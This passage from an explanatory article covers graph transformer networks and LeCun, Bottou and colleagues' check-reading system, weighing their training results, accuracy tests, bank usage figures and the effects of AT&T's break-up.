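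GTNs avoid the problem by adding up the raw penalties along each path and converting them only once, at the end:

probability of a reading = e^(−forward penalty of its paths) / e^(−forward penalty of all paths)

John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Pereira reached the same solution in 2001 with conditional random fields, which became a standard method for labelling sequences. They started from the theory of Markov random fields, in which local scores need not be probabilities and a single total, the partition function, normalises them all. Bottou and Le Cun called this route elegant and saw it as further justification for their own. The two methods differ mainly in how they compute scores. The original conditional random fields weighted features that the designer chose, which makes the best weights easier to find. A GTN can compute its scores from pixels with a convolutional network, but gradient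 descent may then settle on weights that are not the best.

### Sweeping the network over a line

Candidate cuts still depend on hand-written rules. LeCun and colleagues also tried to do without cuts by sweeping the recogniser over the whole line and classifying whatever was in the middle of its window. This would be very slow with most recognisers, but when LeNet-5's window moves four pixels to the right, it still covers 28 of the previous 32 columns, and most of the features there have already been computed. Sweeping therefore amounts to running one wider network.

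The output needs cleaning up because LeNet-5 may read the same digit in several neighbouring windows, or read a 1 in a window that contains only the right part of a 4. Composing the output with a simple grammar removes such errors. To prepare LeNet-5 for this job, the researchers trained it on digits with other digits squeezed in on both sides and a tenth of the pixels inverted. They showed examples of entangled or broken digits that it read correctly, and said that ordinary cutting would "fail miserably" on many of them. But they chose the examples and gave no error rate, so it is unclear how often the method worked.

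### The pen experiments

The best evidence for global training comes from a system that read words written with an electronic pen. In the check reader, global training adjusted few parameters and made little difference. The pen system scaled each word and turned the pen's path into a small image in which each pixel held five numbers, four for the direction of the stroke and one for its curvature. A convolutional network similar to LeNet-5 read these images.

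LeCun and colleagues first trained the network on about 100,000 separate characters. They then trained the whole system on 3,500 lower-case words with the discriminative forward loss, and tested it on 881 words by other writers:

| System | Word error before global training | Word error after | Character error before | Character error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping, no dictionary | 38% | 26% | 12.4% | 8.2% |
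| Candidate cuts, no dictionary | 22.5% | 17% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Candidate cuts, 25,461-word dictionary | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Global training removed between a quarter and a third of the word errors in all three cases. Without a dictionary, the reduction was about 106 words for sweeping and 48 for cutting, too many to put down to chance. With the dictionary, it was only about 12 words. Global training also gave the network 3,500 words it had not seen before, so some of the gain may come from the extra data and not from training the modules together. A fair control would have been to cut those words into characters by hand and train the recogniser on them separately, though global training was partly meant to avoid that labour.

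Hand-designed knowledge still reduced errors more than global training did. The dictionary had a far larger effect, and scaling whole words instead of single characters had already lowered the word error with the dictionary from 7.3% to 4.6%.

Sweeping did worse than cutting, both before and after global training. LeCun and colleagues called sweeping promising but wrote that "so far it has not yielded better results". Cutting may suit pen input better because the order of the strokes helps show where one letter ends and the next begins.

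### Later work

AT&T received its patent in October 2000. The first claim covers training a network of graph transformers by sending gradients back through it. In the talk *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (2005) recast GTNs as energy-based models, in which a penalty becomes an "energy" and the path is a hidden variable alongside the image and its labels.

The most direct revival of graph transformer networks came from Facebook. In *Differentiable Weighted Finite-State Transducers*, Hannun, Pratap and colleagues (2020) presented a library that computes gradients through operations on weighted graphs. They named it GTN after the networks in *Global Training of Document Processing Systems using Graph Transformer Networks* (Bottou, Le Cun and Bengio, 1997). The library is less general than the original networks because the arcs in its graphs carry only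 symbols and weights. Its loss is the score of the correct paths minus the score of all paths, which is the discriminative forward loss with the signs reversed. Hannun and colleagues showed that connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a widely used loss for speech and handwriting published in 2006, also fits this form.

They tested the library on speech and on lines of handwriting. In one experiment, the system summed over all the ways of dividing a word into common groups of letters, much as the 1998 system summed over ways of cutting the ink. This recovered some of the accuracy lost with larger sets of letter groups. In another experiment, they replaced one convolutional layer with a layer of small graphs. The character error fell from 20.7% to 19.5%, and the new layer had 2,048 parameters instead of 79,000.

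Facebook released the code in October 2020 with Meta AI's *A new open source framework for automatic differentiation with graphs* (2020). Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the repository as archived, with the last code change in September 2021.

Researchers are still working to speed up such training. In *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods*, Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose tools take orders of magnitude longer to compute the gradients than to compute the score, because they store every intermediate sum. Their method needs only the final total, from which the program can later work out the slope for each term as its share of that total, such as the 0.40 for 84 in the example. They have used it on graphs with millions of nodes, though it does not yet run on graphics processors. Their experiments measured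 speed but not whether the resulting systems read or transcribe better.

### Why GTNs had less influence than LeNet-5

In *Graph Transducer Networks explained*, Bottou blamed the presentation. Bottou considered GTNs more powerful than most methods of their kind, but said they were described in "hard-to-read papers" or in the "rarely read second half" of the 1998 paper. Hannun and colleagues instead suspected that computers had been too slow and that no software offered the necessary operations with automatic gradients. Hannun said in a 2021 tutorial, *An Introduction to Automatic Differentiation with Weighted Finite-State Automata*, that new libraries were removing the software obstacle.

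The practical explanation has more evidence. In the 2020 handwriting experiments, one pass through the training data took about five hours with a full graph of transitions between 1,000 letter groups, and less than four minutes after the researchers pruned the graph. In 2026 Ondel Yang and colleagues still described the amount of computation as "a major obstacle". But better software did not bring GTNs into general use, and the gains from extra structure were sometimes small. When Hannun and colleagues added transitions between letters to a CTC-style loss, the character error stayed at about 6.4%. Anyone who needs only CTC can use a fast version written specifically for it. LeNet-5 was also much easier to try. It needs only labelled images of single characters, which MNIST supplied, while a GTN for handwriting also needs a segmenter or a sweeping network, usually a grammar, and images of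 whole words.

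## The check reader: operation, accuracy and use in banks

The check reader combines LeNet-5 with a graph transformer network to read the amount from an image of a check. An American check gives the amount twice, in numerals (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). LeCun and colleagues designed the system to read only the numerals, for simplicity and speed, so it can't catch a misread numeral by comparing it with the words.

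The amount on a personal check is usually in a standard place, but it is handwritten, which makes it hard for a program to read. Most business checks are machine-printed, but they have no standard layout, so a program may mistake the check number or the date for the amount.

### From the check to an amount

Bottou and Le Cun gave the example of a business check for $3.45. The amount is written as "$ *** 3.45", and the words "not to exceed $10,000.00" appear elsewhere on the check.

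The first stage, field location, uses the layout and the ink's density and grouping to find rectangular zones that might hold the amount. On this check it finds three: the real amount, the $10,000.00 limit, and "45/xx", the cents at the end of the legal amount. Each zone gets its own arc in a graph, with a penalty that depends on its position, size and shape. The program keeps all three because it is often very hard to tell which zone holds the amount without reading them. On handwritten checks, a single candidate may consist of two zones, since the cents may sit above a fraction bar, out of line with the dollars.

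The second stage, segmentation, makes the candidate cuts in each zone. One of its rules, "hit and deflect", can separate two zeros that touch. The program drops a line from the top of the zone. When the line meets ink, it slides along the edge, and when it gets stuck in a hollow, such as the dip where the zeros join, it cuts straight down. The program can then repeat this from the bottom up. It gives each group of pieces a penalty based on features such as the gaps between the pieces and how well the group fits the baseline of the writing.

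In the third stage, LeNet-5 reads every group. This version has 96 outputs, one for each of the 95 printable characters and one for rubbish. It needs more than the ten digits because amounts also contain dollar signs, commas and asterisks, and a zone may turn out to hold something other than an amount. In Bottou and Le Cun's diagram, reading the 3 as a 3 has a penalty of 0.1, while reading it as a B has a penalty of 23.6.

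The fourth stage composes these readings with a grammar of well-formed amounts. This removes any path that contains a B, and it would remove a date such as 12/05/96. It can't remove $10,000.00, which is a perfectly good amount. In the last stage, the Viterbi algorithm picks the path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose three paths have penalties low enough to matter:

| Reading | Zone | Cuts | Characters | Grammar | Total |
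|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $***3.45 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| $***3.45, cut differently | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| $10,000.00 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The limit has the clearest characters, so a program that scored only the characters would choose it. The check reader chooses another candidate because the limit is in an unlikely place for an amount.

### Which checks go to a person

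The system also needs a confidence score to determine whether to accept its answer. LeCun and colleagues used the probability the system assigned to that answer. They computed it from the discriminative forward loss, as in training, but with the system's answer in place of the correct label. The total penalty of the best path is a poor measure of confidence because it ignores the alternatives and increases with the length of the amount, even if every character is clear.

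In the example, the confidence in $3.45 is 0.96. If the limit were where amounts usually appear and its total fell to 2.5, the confidence would drop to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept the first check and reject the second, although its best answer for both is $3.45.

In their 1997 conference paper, Le Cun and colleagues described a simpler score that counts only the best path to the answer. In the example, that score would be 0.53, because the second way of cutting the same $3.45 counts as a rival. The 1998 version doesn't send a check to a person merely because two sets of cuts lead to the same amount.

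A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but sends more checks to human operators. According to LeCun and colleagues, the bank considered a reader economically viable if it read half of the checks with less than 1% error, which they wrote as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. At those rates, one in every 51 accepted checks would go through with the wrong amount. As with zip codes, a reject presumably cost far less than an error.

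### Two accuracy tests

The 1997 paper reports a test on a "natural" mixture of business and personal checks. The system read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%. These figures exactly match the threshold for viability, although Le Cun and colleagues said the system was above it. They gave neither the number of checks nor the proportions of the two kinds, so it is impossible to tell how much chance might have affected the result.

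The 1998 paper describes a different and easier test, on 646 business checks that a program had classified as machine-printed. LeCun and colleagues compared the new system with its predecessor on the same checks (the counts follow from their percentages):

| System | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 68% (about 439) | 31% (about 200) | 1% (about 6) |
| New | 82% (about 530) | 17% (about 110) | 1% (about 6) |

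The new system read about 90 more checks correctly and cut the operators' work on this group by almost half. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The error rate is much less certain because it is based on about six errors in 646 checks. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%, so the test can't show that the system stayed below the bank's limit.

The choice of checks may also have raised the 82% result slightly. The program classified a check as machine-printed if it detected printed characters near a dollar sign in the standard position, or if it found nothing there but found a possible amount somewhere else. The test therefore left out business checks on which the program found no possible amount, although failing to find one is one of the ways a reader can fail. This affects the 82% more than the comparison between the two systems, since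 both read the same checks.

LeCun and colleagues also cited an independent 1995 test in which systems integrators found their reader better than other commercial ones. They named no competitors and gave no figures, so the test is weak evidence for the "record accuracy" claimed in their abstract, but it does show that other commercial readers existed. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) credits AT&T with selling the first machines that could read handwriting on checks, but LeCun and colleagues claimed only that theirs was "one of the first" to reach the viability threshold on a representative mixture of checks.

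### What caused the improvement

LeCun and colleagues gave three main reasons for the rise from 68% to 82%. The recogniser was bigger and had more training data. The new design made much better use of the grammar. The design also made rules easier to test and settings easier to adjust, because the general graph operations, a few hundred lines of code, were separate from the knowledge about checks. They considered this "more important than it seems". They didn't test the three changes separately, so it isn't known how much each contributed.

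Global training had only a minor role, because it adjusted few parameters. Bottou and Le Cun reported in 2005 that it had adjusted only the last layer of the network and the scaling factors for the grammar's scores, because only a few thousand check images were available. They called this "just enough to make the various submodels work smoothly together". The field locator and the segmenter came from the previous reader, and engineers had tuned their settings by hand.

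Most of the learning took place before the modules were connected. The network first trained on 500,000 images of printed and handwritten characters, along with randomly distorted copies. It then trained on characters that the segmenter had cut out of real checks and that people had labelled by hand, and it learned to reject bad cuts. Global training was supposed to make this kind of manual work unnecessary. In their general description, LeCun and colleagues wrote that the entire system learns from whole checks labelled only with the correct amount. The design allows such training, but the reader they tested made much less use of it.

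The evidence therefore supports graph transformer networks more as a way to organise a reading system than as a way to train one. A program that keeps several possible zones, cuts and readings until the end can use the grammar to choose among them. Le Cun and colleagues had found the grammar especially helpful on business checks, where the main difficulty is finding the amount.

Even the organisational benefit applies mainly to business checks. The full system ran on machine-printed checks, while the reader for handwritten and personal checks was based on earlier versions that, according to the 1998 paper, "used the GTN concept in a restricted way". The abstract and conclusion do not mention this distinction and describe a single system that reads both kinds.

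It is also unclear which version of LeNet-5 the banks used. The 1997 paper describes a network with about 90,000 parameters, compared with 60,000 in the 1998 and 2005 papers. The difference comes from the layer before the output, which has 336 units in the 1997 version instead of 84. With 120 inputs and a bias for each unit, that layer has 40,656 parameters instead of 10,164, which accounts for the extra 30,000 or so. The 1997 paper's date is closest to the first installation, but none of the papers explains the change.

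### How many checks the system read

AT&T had bought NCR, a maker of cash registers and bank machines, in 1991, and NCR built the reader into its back-office equipment. The first bank began using it in June 1996. Accounts of its later use differ by a factor of a hundred or more. At the high end, Fortune (2025) reported that NCR's machines at one point processed 10% to 20% of all checks in the United States. In a 2001 talk, Bottou put the figure at 20 million checks a day, or about 10%.

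These shares can be compared with the Federal Reserve's estimate that American banks paid about 42 billion checks in 2000. Counting 250 working days a year, and taking "several million" as three to five million, the published figures imply:

| Source | Figure | Checks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Le Cun and colleagues, 1997 | millions a month, at one bank | tens of millions |
| LeCun and colleagues, 1998, introduction | millions a month, at several banks | tens of millions |
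| LeCun and colleagues, 1998, abstract | several million a day | 0.75 to 1.25 billion |
| Bottou and Le Cun, 2005 | millions a month, at several banks | tens of millions |
| Bottou, undated note | about one billion a year | 1 billion |
| Bottou, 2001 talk | 20 million a day | 5 billion |
| Fortune, 2025 | 10% to 20% of US checks | 4.2 to 8.4 billion |

The system's growth from one bank to several could explain part of the difference, but not why the 1998 paper gives the figure "per month" in its introduction and "per day" in its abstract. According to the results section, the system had been reading millions of checks a day since June 1996, while the 1997 paper gives millions a month for the same early period. The introduction may preserve an older figure. Bottou and colleagues had also written "per month" in the abstract of another 1997 paper, and the sentence in the 2005 paper closely follows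 the earlier wording.

A billion checks a year is the best supported figure for the system's long-term use. It comes from one of the designers, covers more than a decade and works out at four million checks per working day, which is consistent with the 1998 abstract. It would have been about 2.4% of American checks in 2000. The 10% figure is possible, since 20 million checks a day would have been about 12% of the total. But it is hard to reconcile with an average of one billion a year, because a single year at that rate would equal five years of average use. It may describe a short peak, or count every check that passed through the machines, including those the system rejected. A share of 20% would have required about 34 million checks every working day, far more than any figure from the designers. All of these numbers come from the researchers or journalists, not from NCR or the banks.

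### The break-up of AT&T

In 1995, the researchers and engineers were at a restaurant celebrating the launch of the check-reading machines when AT&T announced that it would split into three companies. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that the project "kind of disappeared on the day of its biggest success". Those machines probably used an earlier version of the reader, since the one in the 1998 paper was not used in a bank until 1996. The group was already working on check reading by 1993, when LeCun was photographed with a computer that could read handwritten checks.

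The split separated the people who had built the system. In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, LeCun described where each part went:

- The researchers stayed with AT&T, in the new AT&T Labs.
- The engineers who had turned the research into working recognition software went to Lucent Technologies, which also kept the Bell Labs name.
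- The business that sold the machines to banks went with NCR, which became independent again.

AT&T's lawyers assigned the patents on convolutional networks to NCR as well. According to LeCun, nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was, and the inventors of the Bell Labs version now worked for a company that didn't own it. He said such patents stop people from working on their own ideas, and he celebrated with champagne when these expired in 2007. The interview includes no example of NCR using them against anyone, so their practical effect is uncertain.

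Banks kept using the reader for years after the break-up ended the collaboration. The researchers wrote their long paper after the project was over. LeCun told Mitchell that they finished the technical work in 1996 and took another two years to write it up. By then LeCun was running a department at AT&T and working with Bottou and Haffner on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents so that people could share them over the internet.

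Accounts differ on how far the split forced this change. MIT Technology Review wrote that AT&T directed LeCun to work on other things. In the interview with Mitchell, LeCun said he chose a new subject for the department and decided to leave neural networks, when other researchers had lost interest in them and the internet was attracting attention. Losing the engineers and the product made it harder to continue, but the decision seems to have been partly LeCun's own. He returned to neural networks after leaving AT&T in 2002.

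### Checks today

Banks now have fewer checks to process. The Federal Reserve counted about 11 billion checks in 2021, roughly a quarter of the number in 2000. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to stop issuing most paper checks by the end of September. Software still reads the amounts on the remaining checks, now often from photographs that customers take with their phones. American law has let banks clear checks from images since 2004, so the paper no longer has to travel to the paying bank.
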